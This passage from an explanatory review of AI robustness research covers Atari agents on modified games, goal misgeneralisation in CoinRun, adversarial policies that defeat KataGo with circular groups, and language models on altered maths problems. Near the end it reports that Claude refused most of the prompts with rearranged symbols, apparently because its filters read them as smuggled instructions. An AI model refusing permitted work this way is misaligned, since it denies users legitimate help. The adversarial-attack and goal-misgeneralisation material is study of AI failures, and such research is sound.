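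### Agents that receive objects instead of pixels

Agents that work with objects lost less of their score. The readable agents from the Pong study lost under 30% on 9 of the 15 games. Another type of agent received only a black-and-white map of where the objects were. Its Boxing score stayed at 96 when the player turned red, and its Pong score fell from 19 to 12 when the opponent stopped.

This is partly because the researchers had already simplified the agents' input. The map left out colours, so changing a colour did not affect it, and the readable agents got their objects from the game's memory, so they never had to recognise them. Someone had also decided in advance that positions and distances matter. The agents with the map had trained on only 40 million frames, which might have left them less closely fitted to the original game. Working with objects did not help much when the rules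 of play changed, and every object-based agent still lost a large part of its score on most of the games with changed rules.

### How people did

Blüml and colleagues recruited people aged 18 to 73 online and assigned each to one game. Participants practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for 15 minutes as a test, and then played the changed version for 15 minutes. They could earn a bonus for high scores. In all, 160 people finished, and the researchers excluded those who had clearly stopped playing or reported technical problems. The paper gives the number remaining as 128 in two places and 134 in another, which is eight or nine people per game.

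People scored higher on 13 of the 15 modified games, and much higher on 11. The exceptions were BankHeist and Ms. Pac-Man. The change to BankHeist may not have made it easier, because the new police cars constantly chase the player, although each robbery is also worth more. In Ms. Pac-Man, people lost 37% of their lead over a random player, and IMPALA lost 87%. The researchers suggest that the participants were tired or had learned a safe route that did not exist in the new maze. The second explanation would mean that people made the same kind of mistake as the agents. Scores varied so much from person to person that the result for any one game is uncertain.

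### How fair was the comparison?

The measure compares changes in score, but people and agents started from very different levels. PPO scored −15 in Pong after the opponent stopped moving, which was about what people had scored on the normal game. In Breakout, IMPALA lost three quarters of its score and still got seven times as much as people did. The agents had spent weeks of playing time adapting to one version of a game, while people had practised for 15 minutes and had little specialised skill to lose. The study did not include expert players, who might lose more.

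People could also keep learning during the test. A round of Freeway lasts two minutes and 16 seconds, so 15 minutes allows about six rounds, and someone who hesitated in the first could do better in the rest. Everyone played the changed version last, after up to half an hour on the original. A control group that played the original twice would have shown how much of the improvement came from practice alone. The instructions may also have helped, since an example screen in the paper includes a notice to Freeway players that all the cars have stopped.

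These advantages make the human scores hard to interpret, but they do not explain the agents' failures. An agent that can cross a road through moving traffic but cannot cross it when the traffic stops has not learned a general way to cross roads. The study is better evidence for that conclusion about most of the agents than for a precise estimate of how much more adaptable people are.

### Games without familiar objects

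People also knew what a road, a ladder and a monkey were before they started. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much this knowledge helps. They built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, picks up a key and takes it to a door. Then they changed how things looked while keeping the layout, the rules and the shortest solution the same. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

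| Version | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Objects and ladders are plain coloured blocks | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Objects have misleading appearances, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Objects are hidden among identical-looking dummy blocks | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
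| As above, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
| All of these cues hidden | 20 minutes | 40 |

In the original game, nearly all players went to the key before the door. When both were drawn as plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. The most general knowledge was the most useful. Players lost more time when they could not tell which things were objects than when they could see the objects but not identify them.

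With all the cues hidden, people moved around almost at random. Many gave up, and the researchers had to raise the pay to keep others playing. Several players said they could finish only by memorising the game, a strategy people often criticise in machines.

The full game was too hard for the learning agents of the time, so Dubey and colleagues tested one on a smaller game. The agent got an extra reward for reaching situations it could not predict, and it needed about four million actions whether or not the objects looked familiar. People needed about 3,000 actions with familiar objects and 6,500 without. Even without familiar objects, people were hundreds of times faster, though they still knew about gravity, arrow keys and games in general. The agent slowed down only when similar things no longer looked alike. It then took nearly twice as long, probably because its convolutional network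 was built to treat similar-looking things in similar ways.

Prior knowledge can also hurt. In another small game, a robot stood near a princess, with rewards hidden in the empty space around them. Thirty people assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

These experiments measured how fast people learn a new game, not how well they cope when a familiar one changes. Still, they suggest that part of the human advantage in HackAtari came from knowledge the agents had no chance to acquire. People still recognize a stopped car as a car, and the study included no games in which such knowledge was useless. General-purpose AI models also bring a lot of knowledge about the world to unfamiliar games, such as those in the ARC-AGI-3 test, so results from agents trained on a single Atari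 game should not be applied to them.

### An agent that runs past the coin

The Pong agent loses its ability to return the ball. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a different failure, goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skill but uses it to pursue the wrong goal. The main example is CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward comes from the coin, which in training was always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, usually without collecting the coin.

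The levels varied a great deal, so the agent learned to handle new obstacles. But the coin's position never varied, so "go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every level. The coin still had some influence on the agent, which missed it less often than an agent would have if the coin had been invisible.

"Goal" here is a description of behaviour and implies nothing about desires. To make it precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path τ. The first is that the agent is pursuing some reward function R, and the second is that it is following a fixed rule d with no goal:

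p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible rewards R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over possible rules d

The weights η are the prior plausibility of each reward or rule. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new setting but its paths are, on average, more probable if it is pursuing one of the rewards than if it is following one of the rules. In a small grid world, a policy that went to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random when it started elsewhere. The calculation is not feasible for a game like CoinRun, where the researchers had to infer the goal from the agent's behaviour.

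They also tested whether the agent was instead heading for the wall beside the coin. When they made the wall passable, the agent ran through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. A second component of the agent, the critic, estimates future reward and guides training. Its estimates were highest just in front of the wall, with or without a coin there, and the coin made no noticeable difference to them. The critic had therefore learned to associate reward with the wall, while the component that chose the agent's actions had learned to move right.

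In a related experiment, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When it then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Like many image classifiers, it relied on a surface property instead of shape. Neither choice is wrong, because nothing in training indicated whether colour or shape mattered.

By this distinction, the Pong failure is closer to a loss of skill, even though a similar ambiguity in training causes both failures. Kangaroo is a third case, in which the reward itself is at fault because punching monkeys earns a high score. Langosco and colleagues argue that a capable agent with the wrong goal may be more dangerous than an incompetent one, since it can use its skill to cause bad outcomes.

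More varied training helps if it separates the two goals. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level also found coins in the rest of it. But a little variation is not always enough. An agent trained to find cheese in a maze kept using the cheese's usual location as a guide until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent went for the coin after it continued learning in the changed levels without any information about reward.

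### Hidden rules on unfamiliar boards

*AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules* (Mathew, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether agents can apply a learned rule to new arrangements of objects. The objects are nine coloured shapes on a six-by-six board with a bucket at each corner. The agent has to put every object into a bucket, and a hidden rule determines which moves the game accepts. One rule assigns each colour to its own bucket, while another requires the agent to clear the board in reading order. The agent's only feedback is whether each move was accepted.

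The researchers compared two ways of presenting the board to a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The first used a separate map of the board for each colour and each shape. The second listed each object's colour, shape and position. They then tested each type of agent on the change most likely to cause it trouble.

Agents with the maps were trained on boards where objects stood only on the white squares of a checkerboard. When objects could stand anywhere, the error rate rose from about 25–35% to 55–75% for most rules, and it exceeded 80% for several rules that depend on position.

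The failure is unsurprising given how these agents were designed. Each square had its own inputs and its own possible moves. Black squares were always empty in training, so the agents could not learn what an object there meant or where to put it. Nothing in the network's design made a rule learned for one square carry over to the next. The network that learned the corners in the star-and-moon problem had a similar weakness. A person who had worked out that red objects go in the first bucket would be unlikely to make the agents' mistake.

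Agents given the list of objects trained with 9 objects and were then tested with 16. Their errors increased only modestly for rules that match a colour or shape to a bucket, but much more for many rules about order, which require comparing more objects at once. The two types of agent faced different changes, so the results do not show that the list is better in general.

A separate experiment compared the object lists and the maps more directly. Mathew and colleagues first trained agents on two simple rules, one about reading order and one about the nearest bucket, and then on a rule that combined them. With the object lists, this preparation cut the time needed to learn the combined rule to about a fifth. With the maps, it made little difference. Practice on unrelated rules sometimes slowed the list-based agents down. The researchers tested only agents, and it is not known how much the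 same changes would affect people.

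## Superhuman Go programs that misjudge circular groups

Researchers chose the changes to the Atari games by hand. In a two-player game, they can instead train an adversary to search for an agent's weaknesses while the rules and the board stay the same. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained one against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Their adversary won 97% of its games when KataGo played at a setting far stronger than any person, yet beginners could beat the adversary.

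In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures the group and removes it from the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is normally safe, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

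### A network combined with search

KataGo's neural network takes a position s and produces a probability P(s, a) for each possible move a, along with an estimate of who will win. The program then searches through possible continuations. Each "visit" walks down the tree of positions examined so far and adds a new one. In the standard version of this method, the walk follows the move with the highest value of

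Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q is the average estimate so far after that move, N is the number of earlier visits to the position or the move, and c is a constant. Search therefore concentrates on moves to which the network assigns a high probability or whose average estimate so far is high.

KataGo plays against itself and trains its network to predict the moves that search chooses and the results of the games. Wang and colleagues estimate that the network played like a weak professional without search and that searching with 128 visits per move made it superhuman. But search relies on the same network to evaluate each position. If the network misjudges a whole type of position, search helps only when it looks far enough ahead to reach positions that the network judges correctly.

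### Training an opponent against a fixed program

The adversary began as a random network and played against fixed versions of KataGo, first early, weak ones and then stronger ones with more search. It learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network to predict replies but had no access to its weights.

The first adversary exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. It got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. On average, KataGo's network predicted a win by about 134 points when the program was one move from losing by 86. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

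The researchers then trained a second adversary against the repaired program, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own training. This adversary won without the passing trick and also beat the original KataGo.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

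The last two figures are uncertain by more than 10 points in either direction. Even so, 10 million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, and the adversary used only 600 visits.

### The circular trap

In one typical game, the adversary played so badly at first that KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. From move 20, the adversary built a small group that looked doomed, and KataGo surrounded it with a loop of stones. Over more than 100 moves, the adversary surrounded the loop from outside. KataGo could have saved its stones until move 189, with moves that a player with only a few months' experience might have found. In such games, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

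A novice on the research team beat the adversary. The team also let the public play it on KGS, an online Go server, where it settled at a beginner's rank after more than 2,300 games. KataGo beats professionals and beginners can beat the adversary, so the adversary's wins over KataGo cannot come from general skill. Against people, the adversary still chose moves as if it were playing KataGo, which may have weakened its play, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its opponents would have helped much.

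Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, also learned the trap by studying the adversary's games, and then won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot available on KGS without help from a computer. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, though a professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) describes a match in which the world's strongest player received two extra stones and more time to make the match against KataGo roughly even.

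### What goes wrong inside the network

In *Ars Technica article about go*, the forum user luigi quotes a post in which KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggests a cause. Wu thinks the network learns to do something like follow a group's stones in every direction, adding up liberties and eyes until the stones run out. On a large loop the stones never run out, so the network would count the same liberties several times.

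Suppose a circular group has 6 liberties and the stones around it have 10. The circular group should lose a race to capture. But if the network goes round the loop three times, it counts 18 liberties and evaluates the group as safe. Wu estimates that this way of counting works on more than 99.9% of the data from natural games. If so, it is a shortcut that training rarely penalises, which leaves little pressure towards a harder rule.

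There is clear evidence that the loop contributes to the error. Wang and colleagues compared positions that differed by a stone or two, with the loop closed in one and broken in the other. The change barely affected the score and left the best next moves and the groups that could survive the same, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. Two or three of the 256 channels in layer 26 of the network also responded differently across the whole board. Training KataGo on circular positions changed the same channels. When they moved a stone in a position where the loop was already broken, the channels showed no unusual response.

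These channels may only pass on an error from an earlier layer, and the experiment did not test whether the network counts liberties repeatedly. A hand-written routine already gave KataGo's network liberty counts, so a simple miscount cannot fully explain the misjudgment unless the network overrides or misuses those counts.

### How much search helps

More search corrects many of KataGo's mistakes. To test the effect of search separately, Pelrine picked ten positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move, each the last position from which it could still have won. KataGo ranked a winning move first in two of the positions with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000, and in eight with 500,000.

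But these games came from an earlier version of the adversary, trained only against limited search. The final version set deeper traps. When it beat KataGo at 10 million visits, the decisive mistake came on average 8.4 moves before the possible capture, compared with 6.4 in the earlier games. The team also took five lost positions from games at 1 million visits and gave KataGo 1 billion visits for each, about a hundred times as much search as programs typically use in tournaments. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five, though this is a small sample.

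### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developers tried to fix this weakness by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from circular positions, a form of the adversarial training that researchers use for image classifiers. By May 2023, the original adversary won 6% of games against KataGo without search, and none of 50 when KataGo had 32 visits. After the adversary trained further, however, it won 47% of games when KataGo had 4,096 visits.

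In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later networks from the same programme and two defences of their own by training new adversaries against each.

| Defended program | New adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% |

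The first two rows are separate attacks. After the developers added positions from the first attack to KataGo's training, that attack's win rate at 4,096 visits dropped from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then found another attack, which used a larger, more elongated loop. The rise from 27% to 56% is probably because the second attack is more effective, not because the extra training made KataGo weaker. The second attack also did better than the first against the December network, winning 35% of games at 65,536 visits.

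The nine-round defence alternated between training KataGo to beat the latest adversary and training the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. With at least a low search setting, each new version of KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries. The final version still lost to the next adversary, and it was also slightly weaker at ordinary Go. Another adversary, trained without access to the intermediate versions, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence made attacks harder.

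All nine adversaries used circular groups, varying the size and position of the loop and the stones inside it. A person would see these as versions of the same trap, and knowing how to avoid one would almost certainly be enough to avoid them all. KataGo's developers had trained it on many examples of circular groups, and it became good at those versions but did not reliably handle new ones. It still had not formed a dependable concept of a group that closes on itself.

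For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer. Convolutional layers pass information between neighbouring points, which might encourage the step-by-step walk that Wu described, and a transformer is not limited to neighbouring points. With 65,536 visits it played at about the level of a top professional, but lost 78% of games to an adversary trained against it. The original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, also won 2.5% of games when the transformer had 512 visits.

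The transformer had only 16 layers, perhaps too few to process a large loop on a full-size board. But it made the same mistake on an 11-by-11 board. In a position that Black should win, it gave White an 80% chance of winning when the loop was closed and a 2% chance after one stone was moved to open it. The weakness therefore does not require a convolutional design, though a much deeper transformer might still avoid it.

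Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the likely remaining cause. An idealised form of self-play leads, in theory, to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but two copies of KataGo rarely build large loops and fight over them, so self-play rarely exposes the error. This explanation fits all the programs tested, but it rests partly on ruling out convolution. Nobody has shown that an equally strong program trained in another way would not share this weakness.

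### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

Training to correct particular blind spots and misjudgements in KataGo continued through 2025, according to its *Extra Networks* page. KataGo's training site lists a very strong new network from April 2026 and more than 95 million training games. The project has since released transformer networks, and AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights. However, AI Sensei sells game analysis based on KataGo, and its report concerns ordinary use, which is poor evidence of how the networks would perform against an opponent trained to find their errors. It is unknown whether a new adversary could still beat the 2026 networks with a circular group.

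### Could an opponent do the same to a person?

The adversary had an important advantage because it trained for 545 million steps against programs that did not learn from their losses. A person who lost a large circular group would probably be more careful in the next game. To give an adversary the same advantage over a person, researchers would have to erase the person's memory after every game and let the adversary practise for years. It might well find unknown human blind spots. Since this experiment is impossible, the fact that we know of no such blind spots is weak evidence that people have none.

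The objection explains this particular failure less convincingly. If the adversary had only memorised the quirks of one fixed player, its strategy should not have worked against other programs. Yet it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never trained against. Those rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs. People have also used the circular strategy to beat both programs and several other leading ones.

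Tseng and colleagues propose a test of whether a program is "human-robust" that works even if people have blind spots. An observer who knows how the game will go picks the moment when the program is about to make its losing mistake, and a person of ordinary skill takes over without being told what is wrong. The program fails the test if the person would consistently and deliberately choose a much better move. Tseng and colleagues judge that an amateur would make the right decision against these attacks virtually every time, usually by capturing the small group inside the loop before the adversary can capture the loop.

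Beginners can save a group by accident rather than deliberately, because they often waste moves capturing stones that were already lost. An early version of KataGo also escaped some traps by making unnecessary defensive moves. But an amateur can understand why the circular group is in danger, and Tseng and colleagues note that a novice can easily be told how to defend it. KataGo needed new training positions for each variation, and Pelrine still beat the December 2023 version, playing at 4,096 visits, on the third attempt with the larger loop.

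## Language models given altered mathematics problems

KataGo learned to handle the circular positions in its new training data, but not every new version of them. A language model's correct answer to a mathematics problem may likewise depend on the problem's resemblance to others in its training data, rather than on a method that works for every problem of its kind. School mathematics is useful for testing this because researchers can change a problem slightly and still know the right answer.

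The best-known experiment is by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*. They took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular collection of more than 8,000 grade-school word problems that models may have seen in training. They turned the questions into templates whose names and numbers could be changed, and generated 50 new versions of each. They also made versions with an extra clause or an irrelevant sentence.

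| Version | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Mara bakes 24 rolls in the morning and 18 in the afternoon and packs them in bags of 6. How many bags does she fill? | 7 |
| New name and numbers | Tomas bakes 40 rolls in the morning and 32 in the afternoon and packs them in bags of 8. How many bags does he fill? | 9 |
| Added clause | As above, but Tomas keeps 8 rolls for his family and packs the rest. | 8 |
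| Irrelevant sentence | As in the second version, but 8 of the afternoon rolls are a little darker than the others. | 9 |

The template here has three numbers, x, y and z, where z must divide x + y, and the answer is (x + y)/z. Someone who understands the problem should be able to solve it for any numbers that meet this condition.

Twenty-one of the 25 models did better on the original questions than on the typical new version. Changing the numbers affected performance more than changing only the names, which made little difference. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were reproducing reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

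At least three faults could lower a model's score on altered problems. The model may have memorised the published questions, in which case it should do worse on unpublished questions that are equally hard. It may have trouble with tokens, the short chunks of letters into which it splits text, in which case rearranging letters should lower its score more than rearranging whole words. Or it may be unable to work out how the quantities in a problem relate, in which case it should fail on normally written problems when a sentence is irrelevant or makes the question impossible to answer.

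### New names and numbers

Some of the evidence for fragile reasoning was weak. Mirzadeh and colleagues divided the new questions into 50 sets of 100 and found that the best and worst sets differed by more than 12 percentage points for Gemma2-9B and by about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. But if a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right, its score on 100 questions has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 points. The best and worst of 50 such sets would typically differ by about 18 points, so a model that only makes occasional random mistakes could show as much spread.

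In 2025 ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* used the experiment as a case study in how to apply basic statistics to such results. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, then repeated it with 20 of the models. The 50 versions of a question share its difficulty, so they don't count as 50 independent pieces of evidence. To allow for this, the researchers modelled the odds of a correct answer as

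ln(odds) = a + b·v + uₜ.

Here v is 1 for an altered question and 0 for an original one, uₜ is the difficulty of template t, and b is the effect of the alteration. The effect was statistically significant for only 8 of the 20 models.

The altered questions also tended to contain larger numbers, which make arithmetic harder. Długosz and colleagues measured this by adding the base-10 logarithms of all the numbers in a question. For the baking problem, the sum is 3.4 in the original and 4.0 with the new numbers. After they allowed for this difference, half of the remaining cases were no longer statistically significant.

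The researchers also changed the worked examples given to the models before each question. If a drop disappears when the model writes a program and a computer does the calculation, the likely problem is arithmetic. If it disappears when the model first lists the given quantities, the model was probably losing track of them. For five of the eight models, the drop stopped being significant under all four new formats, including one that only reworded the solutions, which suggests that these models depended on familiar phrasing. One small model, phi-2, still had a significant drop with both formats in ordinary language but not when it wrote programs, which suggests that its problem was arithmetic. These diagnoses are tentative because, with only 100 templates, a small but real drop can easily fall short of significance.

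Changing the numbers in a problem barely affects newer models' accuracy. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, 1,000 pairs of original and altered questions. Its accuracy fell 1.3 points, from 97.9% to 96.6%, when it reasoned in words, and 1.7 points when it wrote a program. Since writing a program did not make the drop smaller, the remaining errors probably came mainly from something other than arithmetic, such as a wrong equation, which a program would not correct.

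### Added clauses

Mirzadeh and colleagues also made questions longer. In one original question, a phone call costs less per minute after the first 10 minutes. They added a second price cut after 25 minutes, then a discount on large bills. Accuracy fell with each addition, by a larger amount each time.

Longer problems give any solver more chances to make a mistake. A solver that gets each step right 98% of the time will get four steps all right about 92% of the time, and eight steps about 85% of the time. A constant error rate per step would not by itself make accuracy fall by more with each added clause, but one clause can require several extra steps, as the discount does. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the models had missed the structure of the problem.

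Small networks show more directly how arithmetic can go wrong. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained transformers to add four numbers of up to three digits. People start with the units because they need the carry from each column to finish the next. The networks learned the leading digit of the sum first and the units last. The leading digits of the numbers are correlated with the leading digit of the sum, whereas the units digit of any one number doesn't help predict the units digit of the sum unless the other three are known. The networks apparently learned the strongest correlation first. When the researchers replaced the leading digit of each sum with a random one, the networks failed to learn the other digits.

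Other networks learned to sort four numbers, but sometimes combined parts of two numbers into a number that was not on the list. This happened in 6.6% of cases when two comparisons between digits gave opposite orders, and in 3.6% when they agreed. A rule that compares numbers digit by digit from left to right would ignore the conflicting digit.

Zhao and colleagues also gave ten open-weight language models word problems with one to six extra clauses, and all ten became less accurate as clauses were added. The models often left a term out of the final sum or counted it twice. These errors resemble those of the small networks and may have the same cause, but the experiment does not show that they do.

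### Irrelevant sentences

Mirzadeh and colleagues found the largest drops in accuracy, up to 65%, when they added sentences that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Including eight solved versions of the same question in the prompt helped only some models. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that similar sentences in the training data had usually called for a subtraction. If so, the models had learned to associate such sentences with subtraction.

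*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) offers another explanation, that many of the added sentences were ambiguous. The original irrelevant sentences are not public, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write new ones. They then asked GPT-5.5 which of the 945 usable sentences were truly irrelevant, and it kept only 117. One excluded sentence said that a review had changed some of a basketball player's three-point baskets to two-pointers, which could reasonably affect the total.

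With all the sentences included, the drop was about as large as in 2024, when GPT-4o went from 94.9% to 63.0%. With only the 117 approved sentences, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, too little to distinguish from chance. A second model acting as judge kept 36% of the sentences instead of 12%, and the drops were still not statistically significant.

This is good evidence that ambiguity inflated the drops, but the judges were language models too. They may have called a sentence ambiguous because models tend to misread it, and removing such sentences would remove the failures the test was meant to find. Human judges would be a better check. Ambiguity is also a poor explanation for errors in the kiwi problem, since small kiwis still count as kiwis.

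Irrelevant numbers mislead people too. In 1984 the educational psychologist Denise Muth found that sixth-graders solved fewer word problems correctly when the text contained information they did not need. In 1999 Maria Chiara Passolunghi and colleagues reported that children who were poor at word problems remembered less of the relevant information and more of the irrelevant information than good solvers did. Both studies tested children, and neither used the questions given to the models, so the sizes of the effects can't be compared.

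### Questions without an answer

Golsefid (August 2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, tested four models on 4,473 altered versions of 100 GSM8K questions, applying each kind of change at five increasing levels of strength. The study defines a model's collapse point for each kind of change as the lowest level at which its accuracy falls below 80% of its score on the original questions. For example, a model that scores 90% on the originals collapses at the first level where it scores below 72%.

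The two strongest models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, never collapsed when problems were altered with paraphrases, typing errors, new layouts, irrelevant sentences or long padding. The weaker GPT-4o-mini collapsed at the lowest level of irrelevant sentences. All four models collapsed when the question came with contradictory instructions, such as an order to ignore the task.

The models also had trouble with some questions that had no answer. In an impossible version of the baking problem, for example, Tomas might burn 80 of the 72 rolls.

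| Why the question has no answer | Score for recognising this |
|---|---|
| Essential information is missing | 92–95% |
| The evidence is invented | 78–90% |
| Nobody can know the value yet | 36–74% |
| The question is about something invented | 33–67% |
| The premise is impossible | 7–8% for three models, 47% for phi4-mini |

When a problem had an impossible premise, the models usually did the arithmetic and gave a number. The prompt may have encouraged this by asking for a final number in a fixed format, but the models still noticed missing information under the same prompt. Tokenization is an unlikely cause because the problems were written in ordinary text. These failures are the study's best evidence that models can calculate without checking whether the situation makes sense, although all four models are old by the standards of late 2026.

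Schoolchildren also calculate answers to unsolvable problems. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble told 97 young pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. 76 of the pupils combined the numbers into an age. Most of them surely knew that sheep do not determine a captain's age, but the problems in their schoolbooks always had an answer, and calculating with the given numbers usually produced it. Training a model mostly on solvable problems likewise favors calculating, so a wrong numerical answer does not prove that a child or a model lacks the concept of age or number.

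### Scrambled and misspelled text

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) applied 13 reversible changes to problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult high-school competition. The changes left the mathematics intact and included reversing words, mixing in the text of a second problem and writing the text back and forth across a grid. The researchers told the models how to undo every change except one, which only added double negatives.

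| Model | Average drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 52% |
| Qwen3-30B (open weights) | 47% |
| Nemotron-7B (open weights) | 53% |

Claude's result has a different cause from the open-weight models' results. Golikov and colleagues found that Claude had refused most of the prompts that involved rearranging symbols. They suspect, but did not test, that its safety filters misclassified scrambled text as an attempt to sneak in forbidden instructions. The 52% drop therefore does not measure Claude's ability to reason about the problems.

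The pattern of failures among the open-weight models suggests that they had trouble with how text is divided into tokens. They did fairly well when the researchers replaced words with defined substitutes, but Qwen3 and a DeepSeek model dropped to 0% on changes that split words into separate letters. Gemini solved 99% of the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth along the rows of the grid, but 65% when it ran up and down the columns. Qwen3 fell from 16% to about 1%. In the column layout, neighbouring letters of a word are far apart in the sequence of tokens the model receives.

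Decoding such a grid also takes many steps, and long reasoning can itself cause errors. In a separate test, Golikov and colleagues gave the models several ordinary problems in one prompt and scored only the last. All the open-weight models did worse on that problem than when it was given alone. In the scrambling tests, the researchers also counted an answer as wrong if the model reached its length limit of 32,000 tokens. They could have distinguished these causes by scoring the decoded text and the final answer separately, because a model that decodes the problem correctly and then fails has a difficulty other than reading the letters.

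Golikov and colleagues consider the changes easy for a person with pen and paper, but they did not test any people. Decoding a whole problem from a vertical grid would be tedious, and most people could not solve an AIME problem even in plain text.

More ordinary errors also affect strong models. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) added typos, extra spaces and other small changes to standard tests. On six multiple-choice tests, the most harmful change to the words lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning. These figures are higher than a typical drop because they reflect only the most harmful of several changes.

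To measure sensitivity to wording, Romanou and colleagues split the variance of a model's results into two parts:

Var(Y) = variance between questions + average variance within a question.

Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For a model that gets half of its answers right, the variance in Y is entirely between questions if the model always succeeds on the same half of the questions, however they are worded, and entirely within questions if it succeeds on half of the wordings of every question. Variance within questions made up about half of the total for most open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. Each model answered each version only once, so the variance within questions also includes any random variation in its answers.

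Written-out reasoning made Claude Opus 4.5 more accurate but not much less sensitive to typing errors, deleted words and extra spaces. Reasoning corrected 2.4 times as many answers as it made wrong, but these changes still lowered accuracy by an average of 2.38 points, compared with 2.79 without it. They also made the reasoning worse. Romanou and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps only when it remains intact, which is close to saying that it helps when it is correct.

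### Letter strings in altered alphabets

Letter puzzles allow a more direct comparison with people. If a b c d changes to a b c e, then i j k l should change to i j k m, because the last letter moves one place forward. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on such analogies. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell suspected that this success depended on the familiar alphabet. In 2024 they gave people and three GPT models puzzles that used an alphabet with some letters moved, or symbols in place of letters.

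Suppose that e and m trade places, so that the alphabet begins a b c d m f g. Replacing the last letter of a string with the next letter of the alphabet now changes a b c d to a b c m, and i j k l to i j k e. The prompt contains the whole new alphabet, so solvers don't have to guess the order. People's accuracy stayed high, while the models' accuracy fell clearly as the alphabets became less familiar.

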